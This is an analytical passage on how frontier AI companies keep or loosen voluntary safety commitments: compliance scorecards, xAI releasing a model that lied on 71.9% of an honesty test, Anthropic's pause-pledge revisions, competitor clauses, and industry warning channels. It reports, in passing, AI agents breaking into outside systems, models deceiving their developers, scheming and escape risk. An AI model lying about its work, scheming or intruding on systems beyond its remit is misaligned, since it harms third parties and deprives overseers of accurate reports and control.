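Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security would be unwise. But they argue that the companies could probably disclose more at no great risk, since at least one company earned each of the three points on model weight security. They recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it. Companies assess their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, and Salesforce cited a reward scheme for reporting security flaws without making clear that it covered AI. The researchers rejected both claims.

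### Newer scorecards

More recent evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the July break-ins or the training pauses that followed.

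AI Lab Watch (2025) had given seven companies percentage scores the previous July. Its weighting favoured matters that bear on extreme risks, such as preventing a model from scheming against its developer. The three scorecards agree on which companies are strongest, but on little else:

| Company | Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 |
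|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 27% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 17% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the later two) | 77% | 21% | 2.01 (C) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 3% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 5% | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 3% | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | 1% | 0.47 (F) |

Microsoft's scores differ because the two scorecards used different standards, not because the company became careless in the seven months between them. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had done something that matched a modest pledge, while AI Lab Watch judged how close it had come to what the site's author thinks extreme risks require. If both scorecards are roughly right, a company can keep most of its promises and still be far from safe.

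The ranking of the leading developers depends on what the graders value. In the first study, OpenAI beat Anthropic by one point out of 30, which is well within the range of the scorers' disagreements. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI mainly because DeepMind did more to support safety research. That category counted for 14% of the total, and DeepMind scored 56% in it to OpenAI's 37%, which accounts for 2.7 points of the gap of about 3.6. The Future of Life Institute's experts put OpenAI ahead of DeepMind, and two of them singled out the breadth of OpenAI's risk testing.

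Changes over time need the same care. OpenAI's slip from C+ to C reflects a loss of 0.03 from its score of 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). (The 2026 report gives the new grade as C in its table and C+ in its text.) Between the editions, the panel gained a member and the list of indicators grew by two, which could easily move a score that far. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss in this way. But this was also the first time xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and a company that stops answering loses marks whatever it does internally.

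Two of the institute's indicators have little to do with keeping promises: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral, which came last, objected more broadly that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That may explain some low marks, but not why Mistral has no safety framework.

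The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims, has to assume their official reports are true, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. All three scorecards share this weakness to some degree. They are much better at identifying companies that publish nothing than companies that describe good practices they don't follow.

### The promise to publish a framework

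Outsiders can check for themselves whether the companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 kept their promise to publish a safety framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 eventual signatories had not published one, including all three from China.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) lists the organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025. Six of the original 16 Seoul signatories are missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.ai. Five months later Mistral signed the Paris declaration. About 60% of the Seoul signatories had therefore published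 a framework by October 2025, although this was one of the easiest promises in the text to keep.

The 12 companies that published safety frameworks kept their promise, but the frameworks vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, scored all 12 on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve considerably by copying their competitors.

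Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised, regardless of whether they were doing it. A company may break a strong promise or take precautions that it never wrote down. The study's results also show why broken promises are hard to prove. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep discretion over important matters, and all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company promises to consider pausing when a risk becomes severe, nobody can show that it failed to consider it. A count of broken promises will therefore make the companies with the vaguest promises look better.

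### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI made a promise precise enough to break. Gallagher describes what happened in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that records changes to safety policies, and alleged violations of them, on a site called Watchtower. This kind of tracking compares one promise with one event, so it avoids the weighting problems of the scorecards, although the watchdog chooses which cases to pursue.

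xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, consisting largely of placeholders, and a fuller version that August, six months late. The fuller version contained a numerical limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure from Ren and several colleagues. It counts a lie when a model under pressure contradicts the belief it gave in answer to neutral questions.

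A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

This argument has some merit. A programmer who asks for code has little reason to pressure the model into misrepresenting its beliefs, so a test that applies such pressure may poorly predict how the model behaves at work. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act for their users than with ones that only talk. A coding model may change files and run programs, and the user often relies on the model's account of what it did. A model that readily gives false accounts seems more worrying in that job.

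xAI's published rule, as Gallagher describes it, made no exception for coding models, so on her account the company breached it even if it was right about the risk. xAI must have been close to finishing Grok Code Fast 1 when it published the limit, and it could have written the exception then. Outsiders could discover the breach only because xAI had published both the limit and the score, which is more than most companies do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nothing in its procedures connects crossing one to a release decision.

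xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but since she also places it just below the limit, it must be the rate of lying.) A result so near the line is weak evidence that the model met the standard. Suppose the test had 1,000 questions and the model's true rate of lying was 51%. It would still score below 50% about a quarter of the time, by luck alone. Passing also meant only that the model lied in slightly less than half of the cases, which few people would call honest.

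Two of Gallagher's other cases are less clear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity. She argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but said the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

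In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations for any update that materially improved performance, but a spokesperson told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations applied. After further questions, Google said it had also run additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, which suggests that the Deep Think update was already running on a new model.

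Neither company denied making a promise, but both argued about whether it covered the case. No independent body could settle the argument before release.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

All of these promises would have been fairly easy to keep. A promise to stop developing a model is harder to keep, and the companies' record on it is the critics' best evidence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The overall scores of the three leading developers fell by less than a tenth of a point, so the erosion is mostly in the pause pledges.

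Anthropic made the strongest pledge, so its history is the most instructive. Under the original version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. The exceptions grew with each major revision.

| Version | If the required safeguards were not ready | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|
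| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent global catastrophe, and after consulting the government |
| 2.0, October 2024, and 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic would pause | If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards"; Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
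| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic would consider a pause | What competitors do becomes part of the decision itself |

Anthropic did follow the older versions in at least one uncertain case while they were in force. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections that the policy attached to a higher capability threshold, although it had not established that the model had reached that threshold. However, extra protections are a much smaller burden for a developer than a halt.

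Gallagher reports two reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the assurance problem again, and Gan's model suggests how much a developer can lose by restraining itself alone. But Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it promised to pause in 2023, which weakens Kaplan's argument. The difference was that the company had since come closer to the point where the promise might take effect.

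Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave the other reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If admitting that a model is dangerous would force a ruinous pause, the people who test it have a strong motive to find it harmless. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but he argued that when keeping a promise would badly harm a company, the promise can distort the tests it depends on.

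This is a serious argument, and an example with invented numbers shows when it would justify the change. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold. Under a binding promise, the company admits this half the time and always pauses when it does, so it pauses in 50% of cases. Without the promise, it admits the danger 90% of the time but pauses in only a tenth of those cases, or 9% overall. In another 81%, the public knows about the danger and the company carries on. The looser policy protects people better only if someone else, such as a government, intervenes in more than about half of that 81%. In early 2026 that was a lot to expect of the US government.

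Critics say Anthropic could have dealt with the bias in judging its own models more simply, by keeping the promise to pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line. That would remove much of the pressure Karnofsky described, but it would not answer Kaplan's argument, because an honest finding that a model had crossed the line would still stop Anthropic while its competitors carried on.

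One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce returns. Gallagher partly agrees with Anthropic. She thinks the policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it bound only Anthropic. She is more critical of the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's 2025 law on safety frameworks. It attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers, so the detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where they could not be enforced under the law.

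Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, rather than breaking it, and gave reasons, which is more honest than quietly ignoring it. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. But a rival that was counting on Anthropic to pause at a certain threshold has lost that assurance whether the promise was withdrawn or broken, and a scorecard that compares conduct with the current text of a promise would record no failure.

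Anthropic's record after February 2026 is better than the revision alone would suggest. In April the company froze its training environments, though no promise to pause required it to. But the freeze lasted only about a month, and nobody knows whether, under either version of the policy, Anthropic would have accepted a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders.

### Relaxing safeguards when competitors do

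Many developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if others have weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, openly or by implication, to the risk of their models relative to competitors'. Anthropic's clause was in version 2.2 of its policy, which has since been replaced.

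The clauses rest on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. This is reasonable to measure, and regulators in transport and nuclear energy use it too, but taking a competitor's product as the starting point is unusual. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

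OpenAI's April 2025 version is the most careful. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only after rigorously confirming this and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are similar to those of public models with weaker security.

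Under Meta's definition, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, two developers could release equally dangerous models at about the same time, and each could claim its model was below the threshold because the other model would have made the catastrophe possible anyway. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

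The argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, strict safeguards on another company's model may delay a useful product without saving anybody. Williams and colleagues think this holds only under conditions that often fail. The terrorist has to know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. If he knows only the safer model because it is more famous, lowering its safeguards helps him. The two models must also have no complementary strengths, and researchers have shown that people can do more harm by combining models than by using any one of them.

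The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives suicidal users dangerous advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people, and the total harm grows with the number of users. Loss of control is similar. Williams and colleagues describe a model with a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control. A second such model roughly doubles the risk, without counting what two escaped systems might do together.

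To use its clause, a developer also has to know things about a rival that it usually can't find out. It must judge whether the rival's model has passed a dangerous threshold, which companies struggle to judge for their own models, and whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, when companies keep some of them secret. Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the frameworks of how developers would make either judgment. Competitive pressure is likely to bias these judgments, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to think badly of its rivals' precautions.

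Such errors can spread. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six developers all have such clauses and good safeguards, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has cut corners. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That developer then lowers its safeguards, and the others can lower theirs without making any mistake. Williams and colleagues call the general pattern a race to the bottom, because the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. They also describe a slower version, in which each company accepts an increase in risk that looks small. If six companies each raised the total risk by 5%, the combined increase would be 34%.

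Under a competitor clause, a developer starts out careful and relaxes only if others turn out to be careless. This has one advantage over a conditional commitment to slow down, since nobody has to wait for anyone else to go first. In the assurance game, this is a sensible strategy for a willing developer if it demands strong evidence before relaxing. OpenAI's conditions come closest to requiring such evidence. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the careless developer, which limits how far it can lower its protections, although one very careless company could still lower that limit a lot.

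The condition that OpenAI must announce any change is the most useful one to its rivals. If OpenAI keeps it, rivals can assume that the original safeguards still apply until they hear otherwise. Williams and colleagues quote no similar promise from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, whose competitors would have to work out for themselves whether the safeguards had changed.

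## Can one developer rely on another's warnings and notices?

Several developers exchange information in private, so they do not have to learn about their rivals from published policies alone. If a developer could count on hearing early that a rival had found a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, it would have to guess less about when to hold back. Whether it can count on this depends on what the companies have agreed to tell one another and whether they would believe what they were told.

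### What developers tell one another

Developers share warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most capable models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms could take part, which left out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. The agreement covers three kinds of information. It does not address how a recipient could test what it is told, so the last column of the table is an inference.

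| What members may share | Examples | How a recipient could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), tampered training data | Try the same attack on its own model |
| Threats | Groups trying to get unauthorised access to models, and the traces they leave | Search its own records for the same traces |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking, models acting on their own | Test the model in question, or have one that is nearly as capable |

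The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including detecting threats, designing evaluations and improving safeguards. A developer that learned through the Forum that a rival's safeguards had failed, and relaxed its own for that reason, would seem to be outside those terms. But a rule about how executives may use what they already know is hard to enforce.

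Much less is known about how members have used the channel. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Three months later the Forum claimed that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of notices or describes one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already noted that very few details about how the sharing worked were public.

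The most specific report concerns a commercial problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers, against the owner's terms. The public has some interest in stopping this, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies would have wanted to stop the copying anyway, so the example shows only that rivals share information when each of them benefits.

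OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models directly in a 2025 pilot. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, says the pilot covered only models already on sale, and suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased ones for fear of attracting regulators. A developer can learn from such tests about weaknesses its own staff have overlooked, but it learns little about what its rival is building. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the encryption weaknesses, and a repeat of the 2025 pilot would not have covered those models.

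The newest channel is talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Claims Journal quotes Lehane as saying on 15 September 2026 that the talks had been under way for several weeks, so they began after the July break-ins. He compared them to airlines helping one another with safety. The article gives little support for that comparison so far, because it mentions no agreed measure, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

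### Why a rival may doubt a warning

A developer has reason to question a rival's warning, because the rival gains ground if the developer slows down, whether or not the danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each has a private early-warning system, meaning tests that should reveal a danger before it does harm. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

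One result is that selective disclosure backfires, because a laboratory that shares only its most frightening evidence to strengthen a warning gives its rival a reason to discount everything it sends.

The discount can be large. Suppose there are 20 independent tests for a dangerous ability, and each raises an alarm 60% of the time if the ability is present and 10% of the time if it is absent. The rival initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the ability is present. If the sender names three of the tests in advance and all three raise an alarm, the rival should raise that estimate to 96%. If the sender instead runs all 20 and reports three alarms, the rival should raise it to only about 26%, because at least three alarms would occur by chance about a third of the time even if the ability were absent. The sender may have chosen those three results innocently, since people naturally report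 what worries them.

The paper's other result is a "hysteresis trap", named after the tendency of some systems to stay in an old state after conditions have changed. The laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to trigger joint action.

For example, suppose each laboratory would lose 50 units in a disaster, and a safety project that costs 5 would prevent it. If both laboratories do the project together, it is worth doing whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 10%. A laboratory that does it alone also loses 20 units' worth of market position, so it waits until the chance exceeds 50%. Between 10% and 50%, both could be better off acting together, but neither will act alone. In the earlier calculation, the rival that ended up at 26% is in this range, while the one that reached 96% would have acted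 even alone.

Companies rarely publish the reasoning behind their thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a high threshold reflects a judgement about danger or about competitors.

According to the paper, a warning can be as credible as possible only if the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This fits the Forum's categories fairly well. A company can try a reported jailbreak on its own model and know within minutes whether it works there, so the sender's motives hardly matter. They also matter little for the encryption weaknesses, which mathematicians can check. A report that an unreleased model deceives its developers is much harder to confirm, because the recipient would need access to the model or would have to be seeing similar behaviour in its own.

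A developer that is far behind can't check a warning about abilities its own models lack, so it is the rival most likely to suspect a trick. The sender could supply more detail, but enough detail to check the warning may also teach the rival how to build the dangerous ability. If the danger comes from a model's own motives, the best evidence may be the model itself, which no company will hand over.

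The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much real developers believe one another. It includes a simplified way to score early warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If developers agreed on a scoring method in advance, a developer sending a warning would have less freedom to choose which results to show.

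### When information makes the race worse

Rivals who read a warning about a dangerous ability also learn that the sender has that ability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how such knowledge affects a race between states for a powerful and dangerous technology. The reasoning carries over to companies. In the model, each competitor starts with a certain capability and decides how much effort to put into safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the competitor down. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations, in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

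Learning everyone's capability makes competitors relax if they are far apart, but cut corners on safety to get ahead if they are close. When the gap is wide, the leader can stay ahead without rushing and the laggard has little to gain from rushing. As a simple illustration, suppose performance is capability minus spending on safety. A leader at 0.90 with a rival at 0.30 can spend almost 0.60 on safety and still be in front, even if the rival spends nothing. With a rival at 0.85, it can spend less than 0.05.

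Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In a standard formula, a competitor with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winting if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and near certainty if *m* is 100. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had suggested, based on an earlier model, that open knowledge of capabilities is the more dangerous condition. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in highly decisive races. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners improves the chance of winning less, and competitors who know where they stand put more effort into safety, while those who don't know still take risks in case they are behind.

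Their model also includes the possibility that the loser's technology causes a disaster, which Armstrong and his colleagues had ruled out. The more the loser's conduct matters, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be the ones who cut corners, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

AI developers could be in either situation. Anthropic and OpenAI now know that each has a model able to find the same weaknesses in cryptography, so they know they are close, which is the bad case if a small lead is very valuable. A lead is less valuable if it changes hands often and customers use several suppliers. Under the theoretical model, there is a stronger case for telling rivals about failed safeguards than about new abilities. But one message often conveys both, because a company can hardly explain why a safeguard failed against its AI model without revealing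 what that model can do.

Warnings can fail or backfire even when everyone believes them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the common hope that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would frighten developers into cooperating. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, and a warning shot does little unless it changes the payoffs, for example by prompting governments to impose liability. It can even speed up the race. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. Getting there first reduces the expected harm by a tenth of the harm a catastrophe would do. If a warning convinces the developer that a catastrophe would be five times as harmful as it had thought, it has five times as much reason to hurry. If it considers the two systems equally risky, the expected harm is the same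 whoever wins, so the warning changes nothing.

This result is uncomfortable because developers probably tend to think their own systems are safer than their rivals'. It gives less reason for hope than Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a warning can make joint pacing possible because the companies can watch each other and respond. A warning is more likely to help if developers learn of each other's conduct quickly enough.

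However, learning sooner what a rival is doing does not always help. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, cites a recent model in which transparency is "double-edged". A developer that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see, but if both wait, neither stops. When developers trust each other only moderately, more transparency can therefore first rule out the outcome in which they stop early, and then restore it once detection is so fast that cheating would gain nothing.

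In that model, trust is how likely each company thinks the other is to be rational. With low trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds cuts the chance to roughly a quarter. Occasional private notices would leave developers somewhere in the middle, better informed than before but still able to gain by waiting.

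### Pausing when a rival's model fails

A notice does most good if both sides know beforehand what each will do on receiving it. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, the scheme of 2023 in which one developer's failed test stops the others too, supplies such a rule. The Alaga and Schuett paper sets it out in five steps:

1. Developers, outside evaluators or both test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
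2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with similar models. It also halts their release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. The news can come from the developer itself, from a public announcement, or from a third party such as a shared auditor.
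4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. A third party should probably oversee this.
5. Developers restart only once certain safety thresholds have been reached. Alaga and Schuett think the bar for restarting might sensibly be higher than the one for stopping.

They leave the hardest definitions open, including how dangerous an ability must be and which models count as similar. If "similar" means similar in size and design, a failure at one leading company could stop all of them, but if it means a close copy, few other companies would have to act.

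Participants will also disagree about when to restart. The developer whose model failed has repairs to make, while its rivals, whose models may never have shown the dangerous ability, will want to resume sooner. If each decides for itself, the developer that reported the problem may be the last to resume, and would then have done better not to report it. The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who makes the final decision to restart.

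| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals hear of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Developers publish results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer notifies them | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
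| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor notifies them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | The regulator notifies them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard the voluntary version as a stopgap and would strictly prefer any of the others. They are more enthusiastic about the mutual auditor, which they think is close to the best balance between what society needs and what companies might accept. It also helps with distrust between rivals, because if the same auditor tests everyone's models in the same way, a developer does not have to judge whether a competitor chose its evidence to cause alarm.

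They raise serious objections to their own scheme. Companies that stand to lose billions may not give one auditor so much power. If several auditors use different tests, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A developer under contract can still pay the penalty and keep going. Testing for some abilities means trying to bring them out, so careless evaluators could cause the kind of accident they are testing for. A pause may not help much if the model is already dangerous enough.

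Specialists widely supported the idea, at least in principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. Respondents were less supportive of letting developers scrutinise each other's work, rating it 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. Those who worked at the developers rated it 1.2, though the difference was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Their support fits with OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of tests two years later.

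Developers have put only parts of this in place. Alaga and Schuett wanted the Frontier Model Forum to make a pausing commitment a condition of membership. The Forum's 2025 agreement lets members tell one another about dangerous abilities, which is the first half of step 3. Its published terms contain nothing about pausing after a member receives such a notice.

None of the 2026 pauses that the companies described followed the scheme either. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work because of problems with their own models. Under coordinated pausing, OpenAI's announcement in August should have led Anthropic to ask whether it needed to pause work on its similar models. Anthropic did hold back some training that summer, but it did so because of its own incidents.

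### How late the news came in 2026

The incidents of 2026, in which developers' agents reached systems outside their own companies, were the first serious test of these channels and exposed a gap in the Forum's agreement. Its "threats" category covers people attacking models, so a model's attack on somebody else fits only under the capabilities of concern category, which includes hacking and autonomy. A member could report such an attack to the other five members under that category. But Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July, is not a member, so a notice sent through the Forum would not have reached it directly.

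In May, two months before the break-in, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief explaining how sharing differs from incident reporting. It describes sharing as voluntary, continuous and reciprocal, and reporting as one-way, normally to a government, after a specific event that meets a legal definition. Response, the work of containing the damage, falls mainly to the developer. The brief lists affected parties among those involved in the response but doesn't specify how soon anyone should tell them.

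The Forum argues for some delay. It says that reports will be premature and unreliable if reporting deadlines assume a company has already found the cause, and that members will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Both points are reasonable for a minor fault. But an affected company can change its passwords or disconnect a server long before anyone knows why a model misbehaved, so it needs a first warning much earlier than a regulator needs a full explanation.

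Public disclosure in 2026 was often slow, judging by the dates the developers gave. Anthropic took at least six months to describe the training it had undone in February, and more than four months to describe its April freeze. OpenAI took 22 days to say that it had restarted training in October. Outsiders cannot calculate the delay for the encryption weaknesses, because the companies withheld the discovery dates.

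These are delays in telling the public, and rivals may have heard sooner. The Frontier Model Forum does not publish a list of its notices, and the latest update on its *FMF Information Sharing* page is the May brief, so outsiders cannot tell whether the channel worked well in July or played no part. Confidentiality is sensible for the content of a notice but harder to justify for the date, which would tell an attacker little once the flaw was fixed. A yearly count of notices, with the time between discovery and notice, would let outsiders judge the Forum's claims without revealing the notices' contents.

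A rival relying only on public statements would have had a poor picture of the industry for much of the year. In May, it would not have known about Anthropic's freeze, which could have been useful to know because developers that train models in similar ways may have similar faults. In the three weeks between OpenAI resuming training and announcing it, a company willing to show restraint only alongside OpenAI would have kept holding back, unaware that OpenAI had stopped doing so.

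### Whether competition law stands in the way

Some of the reluctance to talk may come from lawyers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, a test called the rule of reason. An exchange of jailbreaks would probably pass that test. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause is a much harder case, because an agreement among competitors to stop making a product looks like a restriction of output, a standard example of what the Act forbids.

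Even OpenAI's Charter could raise an antitrust problem. Its promise to stop competing with a suitable rival might be lawful if OpenAI made that decision alone. But OpenAI would assist the rival under agreements worked out case by case, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements.

The uncertainty itself leads cautious companies to avoid conduct that courts would have allowed. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew these guidelines, saying they relied on outdated policy statements. Ferguson, who now chairs the Commission, voted against the withdrawal. His vote is compatible with his suspicion of AI companies that ask for exemptions, because guidelines explain the law, while an exemption suspends it.

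Felstead describes several remedies. The agencies could restore the guidelines with a section on AI safety. A group of developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review, an opinion on a specific plan before they carry it out. Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research projects the more lenient weighing and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that. The act currently excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead suggests extending it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and have outside review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats.

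The main bill under discussion is closest to the last of these. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from their models. By mid-September 2026 lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal. Claims Journal also reported that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. The House was about to leave until after the November elections, and the short session afterwards was expected to focus on the Pentagon's budget. That may be less of an obstacle for a clause in a defence bill than for a separate bill.

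OpenAI says it needs no waiver to work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. It is probably right about exchanging safety information, since it belongs to the Forum, which says it designed the agreement to comply with competition law and whose members have been sharing information since 2025. OpenAI also has an interest in saying so, because admitting that it needed a waiver would give evidence to the consumers who are suing it. Amodei wants the developers to agree on limits to the rate of progress, which is much closer to restricting output than exchanging safety information is.

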